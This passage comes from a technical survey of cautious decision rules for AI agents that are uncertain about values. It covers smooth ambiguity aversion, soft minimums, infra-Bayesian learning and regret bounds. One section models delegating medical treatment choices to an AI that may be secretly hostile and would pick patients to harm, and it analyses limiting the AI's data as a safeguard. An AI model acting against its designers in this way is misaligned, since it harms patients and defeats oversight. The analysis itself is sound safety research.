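These weights work much like probabilities over probabilities. *Smooth ambiguity aversion*, a rule that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, uses such probabilities directly. The agent finds an option's expected utility under each distribution, passes it through a function φ, and averages the results. If each "distribution" is certainty in one value hypothesis, the rule becomes

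V(a) = Σ pᵢ φ(uᵢ(a)),

where pᵢ is the credence in hypothesis i. If φ is a straight line, this is plain averaging. If φ rises but flattens out, a loss lowers the total by more than an equal gain raises it, so the agent is cautious.

With φ(x) = −exp(−x/10), the formula gives −(0.9 × e⁻¹ + 0.1 × e²) for A, or about −1.07. A's certainty equivalent, the sure score that would be equally good, is −10 × ln 1.07, or about −0.7. The next table gives the certainty equivalent for each option and the results for the steeper function −exp(−x).

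| Option | Average | With −exp(−x/10) | With −exp(−x) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | **7** | −0.7 | −17.7 | −20 |
| B | 3.7 | 3.7 | **2.9** | **1** |
| C | 6.75 | **5.6** | 2.1 | 0 |

If we write the function as −exp(−kx), the agent picks A when k is below about 0.008, C when k is between 0.008 and about 0.43, and B above that. Maximin is the limit as k grows. An option's certainty equivalent lies between its lowest score m and m + ln(1/p)/k, where p is the credence in the hypothesis that gives the lowest score. The gap between these bounds closes as k rises, but more slowly when that hypothesis is unlikely, so the credence in it still matters at any finite k.

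The table compares the rules on the two changes that caused problems for maximin. In the third column, u4 has a credence of 0.01, and the other credences are lower so that the total is still 1.

| Rule | u1 to u3 | u4 added | 30 added to every u3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A | A | A |
| Hurwicz, η = 1/2 | C | Status quo, B and C tie | B |
| Minimax regret | C | B | C |
| Smooth, −exp(−x/10) | C | C | A |
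| Smooth, −exp(−x) | B | B | A |
| Maximin | B | Status quo | A |

The smooth rule handles u4 well because it takes account of u4's low credence, though at k = 2 the agent would do nothing. It handles a shifted zero badly, because adding 30 to every u3 score has the same effect as multiplying the credence in u3 by e^(−30k), which is about one twentieth when k is 0.1. The choice of k also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score is equivalent to doubling k.

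When every option has a fixed score under each hypothesis, the smooth rule is averaging with φ(u1), φ(u2) and φ(u3) in place of the original functions. The two rules differ when chance is involved, because the smooth rule averages over known odds before applying φ. For example, the mirror image of C scores (3, 12, 0). A coin toss between it and C has expected scores of (7.5, 7.5, 0) and a certainty equivalent of about 6.4 at k = 0.1, so a smooth agent prefers the toss to either option alone. An agent that averaged the transformed functions would be indifferent among the three.

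The smooth rule shares the weakness that Soares found in maxmin expected utility. The earlier gamble that almost always scores −1,000 averages 6 under every hypothesis, so the smooth agent values it at 6 and prefers it to C. An agent that applied φ to each possible result before averaging would reject it.

### Soft minimums in small simulated worlds

A *soft minimum* is a function that stays close to the lowest score without ignoring the rest. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested several soft minimums on agents in four simulated worlds. Each agent had one objective that rewarded finishing a task and another that penalised side effects. In one world, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and sometimes drops and breaks one.

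One candidate was 1 − exp(−x), which ranks options as −exp(−x) does. It is almost flat for gains above 1, so an agent already doing well on an objective has little reason to do better. Smith and colleagues therefore also tried a function that keeps the exponential for losses but uses ln(x + 1) for gains. With this function, weighting by credence, the agent picks C from the running table, whereas −exp(−x) led to B.

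They compared these functions with an existing method that first brings the side-effect score up to a fixed threshold and then pursues the task. All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so their performance during learning is the more useful comparison. On a measure that combines both objectives, the split function averaged 5.6 in the breakable-bottles world, against 4.6 for the plain exponential and 2.6 for the threshold method. In the other three worlds, the split function roughly matched the threshold method.

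The scores depended heavily on scale, and no function did best throughout. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the task reward in the bottles world by 100, the split function still scored 5.4, but the plain exponential fell to −16.3. When they multiplied the side-effect penalty by 100 instead, the split function fell to −4.3 and the plain exponential scored 4.0.

They also argue that a soft minimum should help agents with dozens of objectives, for which a strict minimum would usually recommend doing nothing. That is plausible, and the u4 column above shows how it could work, but we cannot test it with agents that have only two objectives. For the hard cases, they suggest that the agent ask a person when the cautious rule vetoes the plan that simple addition would choose and no other plan is usable.

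### Can averaging be cautious enough?

The smooth rule often amounts to averaging with different utility functions. Armstrong argued in 2021 that a separate cautious rule is probably unnecessary.

He assumes that someone who prefers a minimum to an average must have a reason, presumably that averaging would go badly wrong in some circumstance. If they can describe that circumstance, he argues, they can also say how bad it would be and what they would give up to avoid it, and they can include this in the utility functions before averaging. The new average will then be cautious where there is a reason for caution, and it will keep the trade-off rates between other goods, which taking the minimum discards. He concludes that averaging can do at least as well as any rule built from the same knowledge, though he says he has not fully proved this.

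The running table gives him some support, since averaging already switches its choice from A to C if the designers raise the credence in u3 above one ninth or lower A's score under u3 below −22.5.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* works through a larger example. People care about five known variables and 100 of another 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. It has a fixed budget, and some of the 1,000 variables are "stiff", meaning that raising them uses 40 times as much of the budget. If utility is the mean of the variables people care about, the agent neglects the stiff ones. If utility is the lowest of those variables, the agent gambles that no stiff variable matters when there are only a few. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that at least one matters is about 99 per cent, so the agent raises all the variables together. It is still maximising expected utility, and its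 caution comes entirely from what the designers told it about utility. Armstrong notes that a soft minimum inside the utility function would also work and would allow bolder trade-offs.

In 2021 he distinguished variables that are merely valuable from those that might be essential, such as the existence of conscious minds. If an essential variable falls below zero, all the ordinary value is lost. Suppose the agent knows that n of N candidates are essential, but not which. An agent that averages treats losing one candidate as losing a fraction n/N of the ordinary value, whereas an agent that uses the minimum treats it as losing everything. If only one candidate in a trillion trillion is essential, the minimum seems absurdly strict.

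The next table gives numbers for his extreme case, in which one candidate is already below zero and trying to repair it would use up nearly all ordinary value for a one-in-a-million chance of success.

| Plan | Variable is not essential (credence 0.9) | Variable is essential (credence 0.1) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt the repair | 1 | 0.000001 | **0.000001** |

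Maximin chooses the repair. An averaging agent carries on, because carrying on is worth 900 on average and the repair is worth 0.9. But the intermediate rules also choose carrying on. Attempting the repair has a regret of 999 if the variable is not essential, while the largest regret from carrying on is one millionth. Hurwicz's rule with equal weights gives carrying on a value of 500 and the repair about 0.5. The smooth rule with k = 0.1 gives them values of about 23 and 0.9. The example is therefore a serious problem for maximin but not for cautious rules in general.

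Averaging cannot reproduce a strict preference for tossing a coin, whatever utilities the designers write down. Armstrong could reply that this kind of hedging has no value unless someone can say what it is for, which would bring the dispute back to whether designers can state their reasons.

### Reasons that are hard to state

Armstrong's argument depends on designers being able to turn their worries into utilities. He grants that they may fear trade-offs they haven't thought of, or may be bad at describing their own preferences, and that a minimum might then be safer in practice. But he asks why a minimum would avoid a problem nobody can describe. If a theorem showed that it did, designers could use the theorem to improve the average.

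Demski's doubts about realizability matter here. If people do not have an exact utility function, there may be no correct set of prices to write down. In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he gives an example of useful knowledge that does not fit the format. Suppose experience shows that when the agent estimates a plan's value at above 0.99, the true value averages only 0.5. The agent should then mark down all such estimates, and the best plans might be those with estimates near 0.989. But this knowledge is about the agent's own estimates, and it is hard to express as another hypothesis about the data or about what people want. Such a correction also needs a record of past mistakes, so it would not help much with extreme plans of a kind the agent has rarely met.

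*AISC team report* adds a practical obstacle, which is that updating beliefs about values takes too much computation to do exactly.

These difficulties do not automatically favour a minimum, because a value that nobody has listed is missing from the minimum as well as the average. Armstrong accepts that averaging fails badly when designers leave out a variable or misjudge what kind it is. He claims only that numerical errors, such as miscounting the essential variables, tend to do little harm.

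How much a small error in credences matters depends on how the loss is measured. If the credence in u3 should be 0.12 and the agent uses 0.10, it picks A instead of C. By the correct credences, A averages 6.4 and C averages 6.6, so the agent loses 0.2 points on average. Measured by u3 alone, the loss is 20 points.

The cautious rules protect better against mistakes about the size of a loss. Suppose the designers know that A is bad under u3 but are unsure how bad. Averaging rejects A only if they enter a score below about −22.5. The smooth rule with k = 0.1 rejects it below about −8.7, minimax regret below −6, and maximin below 1. If the true score is −200 and the designers guess −10, averaging picks A and the other three rules do not. Armstrong can reply that designers who expect such mistakes should average over the possible scores, which is correct if they know roughly how large their mistakes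 tend to be. His argument is strongest when the trade-offs are known. A cautious rule needs less precise estimates, which helps when designers can list a hypothesis but cannot say how much is at stake under it.

### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

Intermediate caution involves a loss, which is easier to calculate when only one decision is at stake. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) uses Hurwicz's rule for a designer who does not know whether an AI shares their goals. The designer, not the AI, is uncertain about the AI's values.

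In their model, a treatment is worth 1 to a patient it helps and −1 to a patient it harms, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of a group would benefit and fixes how many patients to treat. The AI sees further data and picks the patients. In the best case, the AI's preferences match the designer's and the data are as useful as possible. In the worst case, its preferences are the opposite of the designer's and the data let it do as much damage as possible.

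Suppose 4/9 of a group of patients would benefit from a treatment, and the designer tells the AI to treat that many. If the data could identify these patients perfectly, the best case is worth 4/9 and the worst is worth −4/9, because a hostile AI picks only patients whom the treatment harms. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI's data are unrestricted, each unit of best-case gain brings an equal worst-case loss, for any group. Treating more or fewer patients does not improve this ratio. A designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should therefore not use the AI.

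Limiting what the AI can learn does improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the designer gives the AI only data that cannot identify any patients with less than a one-third chance of benefiting, and lets it treat one sixth of the group. A friendly AI can still find patients who will all benefit, so the best case is worth 1/6. A hostile AI has to pick patients of whom at least a third benefit, so the worst case is worth 1/18 − 1/9, or −1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, this arrangement is worth 1/36, while unrestricted data with a treatment rate of 4/9 would be worth −1/9.

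The restriction applies in only one direction. In a group that treatment usually harms, the AI may have data that clearly show who will benefit, but not who will be harmed. In a group that treatment usually helps, the reverse is best.

As the weight on the worst case grows, the designer keeps using the AI longest where they are least sure what to do without it. Fudenberg and Liang consider three age groups in which treatment helps 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients. Calculated from their formulas, the weight at which the designer stops using the AI is about 0.56 for the group at 1/10, 0.71 for the group at 7/10 and 0.90 for the group at 4/9. A maximin designer, with a weight of 1, never uses the AI and so gives up all of its possible benefit.

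These figures assume an AI that is either entirely friendly or entirely hostile, and a single decision with no chance to learn from the results. They also assume that the designer can freely choose a limit on how informative the data are and guarantee that the data stay within it. It could be hard to know what a capable AI might infer from a real medical record.

### Learning from evidence that may be worthless

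Caution can also stop an agent from learning. In Taylor's example, the agent can take a safe option worth 3 under both v1 and v2, or follow a signal and get 5 when the signal is right. Suppose now that the agent knows only that the signal is right between 50 and 100 per cent of the time. Following it is worth 2.5 in the worst case, so a maximin agent ignores it.

This happens in more realistic problems too. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies choices between policies where even unlimited data would not settle which is better. It shows that in a broad class of such problems, ignoring all the data is optimal by the maximin standard.

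An agent that minimises its largest regret has a reason to use Taylor's signal. If it follows the signal and the signal is worthless, its regret is half a point. If it ignores a signal that is always right, its regret is 2 points. It can do slightly better by following the signal at random four times out of five, which reduces its largest regret to 0.4 points. Montiel Olea and colleagues similarly find that when the data leave enough unsettled, every rule that minimises the largest regret sometimes chooses at random.

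*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) calculates how much this kind of caution slows learning. The agent starts with even odds on a yes-or-no question and sees signals that are all equally reliable, but knows only that their reliability is somewhere from 50 to 100 per cent. It chooses in advance what to believe after each possible set of signals. Its regret is the average squared gap between its belief and the belief of someone who knows the reliability.

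After one signal for "yes", the agent should have a credence of 3/4 in "yes". Someone who knew the signal was perfect would have a credence of 1, and someone who knew it was worthless would stay at 1/2. A credence of 3/4 is midway between the two, which minimizes the larger gap.

With more signals, an imaginary opponent who wanted to maximise the agent's regret would mix worthless signals with barely informative ones. The opponent would no longer make the signals perfect, because a long run of perfect signals is easy to recognise. As the sample grew, the opponent would weaken the informative signals. Their reliability in the worst case is about 1/2 + 0.8/√n for a large number n of signals, or 50.8 per cent for 10,000 signals. The agent's largest possible regret therefore never falls to zero, however much data it collects.

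The reliability of real signals does not usually fall as someone collects more of them. If it is fixed at anything above 50 per cent, the cautious agent eventually learns the truth, but in large samples it always treats the evidence as weaker than it is, and its error shrinks like e^(−C√n), where n is the number of signals and C depends on the reliability. For an agent who knows the reliability, the error shrinks exponentially in n. To get from an error of one in a thousand to one in a million, the cautious agent therefore needs about four times as many signals, while the agent who knows the reliability needs at most about twice as many.

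An agent that is unsure how far to trust its overseers' answers is in much the same position. It will need more answers than an agent that knows how reliable they are, but it will not ignore them, whereas a maximin agent might. Not every agent that uses a worst-case rule has to ignore data, though. Cheng (2026), in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, works out when data can improve a maxmin agent's choices regardless of what process produced the data. Common inference methods, such as maximum likelihood, may fail to deliver this improvement.

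## What does infra-Bayesian reasoning add?

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent could match its mentor only because the true world-model was among its candidates. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is for agents whose candidate models never describe the world completely. The agent assigns ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses and applies the worst-case rule from maxmin expected utility only to what each hypothesis leaves unspecified.

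### Why no hypothesis is exactly right

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any family of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be too large for an agent to use, because the physical world involves far more computation than the agent can do. The agent is also part of the world, so it has no room to store a complete model of itself and everything around it.

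Other agents make the problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some set H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may not itself belong to H. If Bob learns with a strategy outside H, Alice's hypotheses about him don't include the strategy he is using.

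An extreme case is a machine that reads a forecaster's prediction of the next bit and then outputs whichever bit the forecaster rated less likely. So the forecaster never gives the actual bit a probability above one half. None of its hypotheses can be exactly right, because if one were, the forecaster would have learned to rely on it and begun to predict well.

### Hypotheses with gaps

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis makes predictions about only part of the world. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how its arm moves and how a cup slides across a table. The people in the house are harder to predict, partly because they react to what the robot did earlier, so the hypothesis gives only a set of probability distributions for their behaviour.

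Formally, a hypothesis h assigns to each action a a closed, convex set h(a) of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. If the set has one member, this is an ordinary hypothesis. If it contains every distribution, the hypothesis predicts nothing. The agent values an action under h by its worst case,

V(h, a) = min over P in h(a) of Σ P(o) r(a, o),

where r(a, o) is the reward for taking action a and observing o. If it has a credence ζ(h) in each hypothesis, it picks the action with the highest Σ ζ(h) V(h, a).

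Suppose an agent may bet at even odds on each bit in a long sequence. One hypothesis is that every second bit is a 1 with probability 0.8, with no constraint on the other bits. Under this hypothesis, betting a dollar that a predictable bit will be a 1 earns 60 cents on average, whatever the other bits are. Bets on the other bits could all lose, so the agent declines them. If a second hypothesis describes a pattern in those other bits, the agent can try a few small bets on it and stop if they keep losing.

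Worst-case evaluation guarantees that, if the world fits h, action a earns at least V(h, a) on average, even if h leaves most of what happens unspecified. Best-case evaluation would not guarantee this.

For a single decision, this is still maxmin expected utility, because averaging the worst cases gives the same result as taking the worst case over every mixture that draws one distribution from each hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel add a way to make the rule work for an agent that learns and acts over time.

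### Planning for a meteor

A common complaint about worst-case reasoning is that an agent that assumes the worst ought to spend its time preparing for disasters however unlikely they are, such as a meteor hitting the house in the next minute.

Suppose an agent is choosing between two slot machines. It gives 0.95 credence to a hypothesis on which the first machine pays a dollar 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. It gives the other 0.05 to a hypothesis on which anything may happen. The worst case under the second hypothesis is the same for both machines, say a score of 0, so the first machine is worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 and the second 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The agent would still choose the first machine if its credence in the second hypothesis were 0.99, because that hypothesis adds the same amount to both scores.

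This reply is less complete when some actions are worth taking even if a meteor is coming. Suppose going to work scores 1 without a meteor and 0 with one, while phoning the family scores 0.6 and 0.2. An agent with a credence of 0.05 in the anything-goes hypothesis goes to work, since work scores 0.95 and phoning scores 0.58. It would do so at any credence below two thirds. But if anything-goes is its only hypothesis, the worst cases are 0 for work and 0.2 for phoning, so the agent phones the family every day instead of working. To escape the objection, it needs a hypothesis that limits how likely meteors are, and a reasonable credence in it.

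Other hypotheses can give an agent a reason to waste resources. If a hidden enemy could do more harm the more energy was available, an agent might improve its worst case by burning all the fuel it could find. Suppose burning the fuel loses 1 point under the ordinary hypothesis and gains 0.3 points under the enemy hypothesis. An agent that weights the hypotheses by credence burns the fuel only if its credence in the enemy is above about 0.77. A strict maximin agent with both hypotheses in its set might burn the fuel however unlikely the enemy was.

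The agent can also learn some of what it doesn't know at the start. If a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, an agent that bets on it will soon find out which side to favour. If the bias may change in any way before every toss, past tosses are no guide to the next one, and no prediction method is guaranteed to beat chance. Infra-Bayesian pessimism is meant for this second kind of ignorance, which observation can't remove.

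### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The maxmin agent bet on "black or yellow" but wanted to switch to "red or yellow" when it learned that the drawn ball was not yellow.

An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the swap by keeping more than a set of probabilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the version for finite problems. It uses *evaluators*, also called a-measures. An evaluator consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and neither number can be negative. The evaluator values a plan with payoff f at

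λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

An *infradistribution* is a set of evaluators, and the *lower expectation* of f is the lowest value that any of them gives f. The agent chooses the plan with the highest lower expectation. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this rule is again maxmin expected utility.

When the agent learns that an event L has happened, it changes each evaluator in two ways. First, it deletes the probability that μ gave to everything outside L, without scaling the rest back up to 1. An evaluator that made the news unlikely therefore counts for less afterwards. Second, it adds to the offset whatever the plan would have contributed, on average, in the cases the news has ruled out. If g is the plan's payoff, and L also stands for a function that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the update is

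(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

In the urn, we need to follow only the two extreme proportions of black and yellow, because every other proportion is a mixture of them. Both bets win on yellow, so after the announcement "not yellow", the offset is the chance, before the announcement, that the ball was yellow.

| Contents of the urn | Probability left on red | Probability left on black | Offset | Keep "black or yellow" | Swap to "red or yellow" |
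|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| No yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Lowest value | | | | **2/3** | 1/3 |

The agent keeps its bet. The values of 2/3 and 1/3 are the same as before the draw, so it has no reason to pay someone to withhold the announcement. Without the offsets, keeping the bet would be worth 0 in the first row and 2/3 in the second, while swapping would be worth 1/3 in both, so the agent would swap.

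The last step rescales the set so that a payoff of 0 in every case has the value 0 and a payoff of 1 in every case has the value 1. In this example, the set already meets both conditions. If the infradistribution contains only one evaluator, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

The drawback is that the agent's choice now depends on payoffs in cases it knows did not happen. If yellow had paid nothing, both offsets would be 0, and the agent would rather bet on red than on black after the announcement. So two agents with the same starting beliefs and the same news can make opposite bets because yellow would have paid them different amounts. The usual defence is that plans are evaluated as a whole, from the starting point, and an agent that dropped its plan halfway would do worse by that standard. People who think an agent should consider only what might still be true will not accept this defence.

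### How fast such an agent can learn

A consistent agent might still learn too slowly to be useful. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper, which they presented at COLT, a conference on learning theory, sets limits on how much reward an agent has to lose while it learns. The agent plays T rounds. In each round, it picks an action, and nature may choose any distribution that the true hypothesis h\* allows for that action, taking into account everything that has happened so far. The agent sees the outcome and calculates its reward from a function it already knows. Its regret is

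T × (highest V(h\*, a) of any action) − (expected total reward).

This regret compares the agent with what it could have guaranteed if it had known h\* from the start. The environment may have been more favorable than h\* required, so the best action in hindsight could have earned much more. But several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them gets close to the best guarantee available under any true one. If "this machine pays at least 0.4 on average" and "this machine pays at least 0.6" are both true hypotheses on the list, a low-regret agent has to average about 0.6.

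Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over T rounds can grow only about as fast as √T in two families of problems, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round by a factor of about ten. In the first family, linear equations determine which distributions each hypothesis allows. Kosoy (2024) had already proved a bound for these problems in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, but it grew with the square of the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, and the new bound grows only with the number itself. The second family is small simulated worlds that have a fixed number of states and actions and restart after every episode. The best earlier bound for these grew as T^(2/3).

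The learning algorithm works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions contradict it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which means no bettor can keep winning forever. The market's predictions therefore cannot keep contradicting a true hypothesis.

The market can still overestimate rewards without contradicting a true hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis implies a reward of at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8. If the market keeps predicting 0.9, its predictions are consistent with the hypothesis but always too high. Appel and Kosoy fix this by adding a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

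They also work out when an agent can learn, in the sense that its regret grows more slowly than T raised to some power below 1. This depends on how much reward is at stake between hypotheses that the agent can barely tell apart. If that amount shrinks like some power of the permitted error ε, and the agent can estimate the hypotheses well enough, it can learn. If the amount shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn.

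The upper and lower bounds on regret are far apart. When the quantity shrinks like √ε, for example, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound only as T^(1/2), and nobody knows the true rate. The theory also requires the list to include a true hypothesis. Whatever that hypothesis specifies must be correct, though it can be incomplete.

The 2025 paper also did not offer an algorithm fast enough to run on large problems. Kosoy and Pathak have since found one for a special case in which the arms (the possible actions) and the outcomes each form a ball and the hypotheses are linear equations. In its simplest version, the learner starts by assuming that nature has very few options and plays the arm with the best worst case. If the average outcome falls outside what it assumed was possible, it allows nature more options. The learner is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true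 but pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. A refined version keeps regret to about √T.

Small changes make the problem intractable. Kosoy and Pathak prove that it is NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) or if the arms form an arbitrary polytope, so there is almost certainly no fast general method. In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis would struggle to find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

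A related paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026), leaves out rewards and studies a learner that predicts a set of possible outcomes. In one example, a car's motion obeys physics but its driver could do anything. The learner makes a mistake if its set leaves out what happens or includes something that the true hypothesis forbids. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N predictions either stays below a constant, grows like √N or grows like N, ignoring logarithmic factors. This result also assumes that the class contains a true hypothesis.

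### A slot machine with a trap

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as slot machines. When the agent starts with a single evaluator, it makes the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

One test used two arms whose chances of paying out could change before every pull. The first arm's chance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second's from 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It does so however often the first arm pays, because that arm's chance could fall to 0.3 as soon as the agent switched. A Bayesian agent may pull either arm, depending on its starting credences. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian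 agent with evenly spread credences would also have pulled the second.

The agent also does well in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. The agent maximises its average winnings by taking only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time. It faces no ambiguity here, because its programmers told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

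The most informative test is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a point 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only outcomes. In a risky world, the 70 per cent arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary credences about which arm is which, but treats whether the world is safe or risky as ambiguous. The Bayesian agents start with a credence in the risky world, and the greedy ones always pull the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the loss compared with the best policy for the actual world.

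| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Starting credence in "risky" | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 0.65 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.015 |

Aryal and colleagues do not state the chance of a catastrophe, but we can work it out from their regret figures. If the chance is c, the trapped arm averages 0.7 − 1,000c and the other arm 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 1,000c − 0.4 to regret. With c = 0.01, that is 9.6, which matches the regret of an agent that pulls the trapped arm once. The 95th-percentile regrets also fit, since the misled Bayesian's is 960, equal to 100 pulls of the trapped arm, and the infra-Bayesian agent's in the mostly safe setting is 40, equal to 100 pulls of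 an arm that is worse by 0.4. So each run probably lasted 100 pulls.

The misled Bayesian's median regret of 609.6 is equivalent to 63 or 64 pulls of the trap. With a one per cent chance of catastrophe per pull, about half of runs would have at least one within 69 pulls, and 63 per cent would within 100. The agent seems to have kept pulling the trap and revised its beliefs only after it lost 1,000 points.

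However, a Bayesian agent would also avoid the trap if it had even a small credence in the risky world. With credence q in that world, it values the better-paying arm at 0.7 − 10q, which is less than 0.3 once q is above 0.04. A Bayesian agent that started at 5 per cent would have left the trap alone as soon as it worked out which arm paid more. The infra-Bayesian agent's enormous advantage therefore depends on comparing it with an agent that assigns a probability below 4 per cent to a risk of 99 per cent. The Bayesian agent's hypotheses also include both kinds of world, and its only fault is a bad starting credence. The experiment therefore does not test what happens when the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses, which is the problem the theory was developed to address.

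In the mostly safe setting, a starting credence of 0.01 is correct. The better-paying arm is then worth 0.6 per pull on average and the other 0.3, so the infra-Bayesian agent earns half of what it could. It can't discover that its world is safe, because it would have to pull the arm it avoids to find out. Yet it has almost no regret by Appel and Kosoy's definition, because an agent that knows only that the world is safe or risky cannot guarantee more than 0.3.

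If the designers had made "safe" and "risky" separate hypotheses and given each a credence, the agent would have behaved like a Bayesian. The theory allows either arrangement and does not determine which uncertainties should be given a credence. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that nobody has yet extended the implementation to large sets of hypotheses or continuous worlds.

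### When the uncertainty is about values

In all this work, the ambiguity is about the environment, and the designers supply the reward function. To make the agent uncertain about values, they have to make each outcome specify both what happens and which value hypothesis is right. The reward is then the score that hypothesis gives to what happens.

The designers must again decide what to assign credences to. If u1, u2 and u3 from the running table are separate hypotheses with their original credences, the agent averages and picks A. If one hypothesis covers all three and leaves their odds unspecified, the agent follows maximin and picks B. The designers can also combine the two, giving weight 1 − p to the original credences and p to a hypothesis that leaves the odds unspecified. An option is then worth (1 − p) times its average plus p times its lowest score. The table shows the result when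 p is 0.1, first when that hypothesis covers u1 to u3 and then when it also covers u4, the reverse of u1.

| Option | Average | Lowest, u1 to u3 | Value | Lowest, u1 to u4 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 7 | −20 | 4.3 | −20 | 4.3 |
| B | 3.7 | 1 | 3.4 | −4 | 2.9 |
| C | 6.75 | 0 | **6.1** | −12 | **4.9** |

The agent picks C both times. Without u4, it does so whenever p is between about 0.01 and 0.75. With u4, it does nothing only if p is above about 0.48, whereas a strict maximin agent did nothing whenever u4 was included. The zero point still matters, because if the designers add 30 to every u3 score, the agent picks A at any p.

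If no observation bears on which values are right, the agent cannot improve on p by watching what happens. Appel and Kosoy's bounds do not apply here, because they require that the agent can calculate its reward from what it sees, and it sees only the event, which is half of each outcome. Designers could define the reward for an event as its lowest score under any of the value hypotheses. The agent could then calculate its reward and the bounds would apply, but it would learn only how the world responds to its actions, not which hypothesis is right.

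An agent can do better if it receives a signal about values and knows roughly how reliable the signal is. Taylor's agent ignored a signal that was right 75 per cent of the time if the signal had already arrived at the start. The agent chose x3, which scores 3 under both v1 and v2, over x1 (5 under v1, 0 under v2) and x2 (0 under v1, 5 under v2).

An infra-Bayesian agent that planned to follow the signal would still follow it after seeing it. Suppose the signal points to v1. The evaluator for v1 then has a scale of 0.75 and an offset of 0, and the evaluator for v2 has a scale of 0.25 and an offset of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. x1 is worth 3.75 under both, while x3 is worth 2.25 under v1 and 4.5 under v2. The agent chooses x1 because its lowest value, 3.75, is higher than x3's, 2.25.

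Sticking to the plan can also cause harm that Taylor's version would prevent. In her example of two equally likely universes, a policy changes the scores under v1 and v2 by (10, −4) in the first universe and by (−4, 10) in the second. Her agent rejects the policy if its designers tell it at the start that they live in the first universe.

Now suppose an infra-Bayesian agent plans to follow the policy in both universes and then learns that it is in the first. Going ahead is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 under v1 and 0.5 × (−4) + 5 = 3 under v2. Holding back is worth −2 under v1 and 5 under v2. (Adding 4 to every score would make the offsets nonnegative without changing the choice.) The agent goes ahead and lowers v2 by 4 points in return for a gain in a universe it knows is not its own.

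## How do theories of moral uncertainty combine rival values?

A person who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong must still decide whether to eat it. If she would remain unsure even if she knew every relevant fact, philosophers call her doubt *moral uncertainty*. Here moral theories take the place of value hypotheses, and each theory scores options by their *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing them.

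### Following a single theory

The simplest proposal, *my favourite theory*, is to do whatever the theory with the highest credence recommends. A theory with low credence then has no influence, however much is at stake. In the running table, u1 and u2 tie for the highest credence at 0.45. The agent could follow u1 and pick C, or follow u2 and pick A, and the loss of 20 under u3 does not affect either choice.

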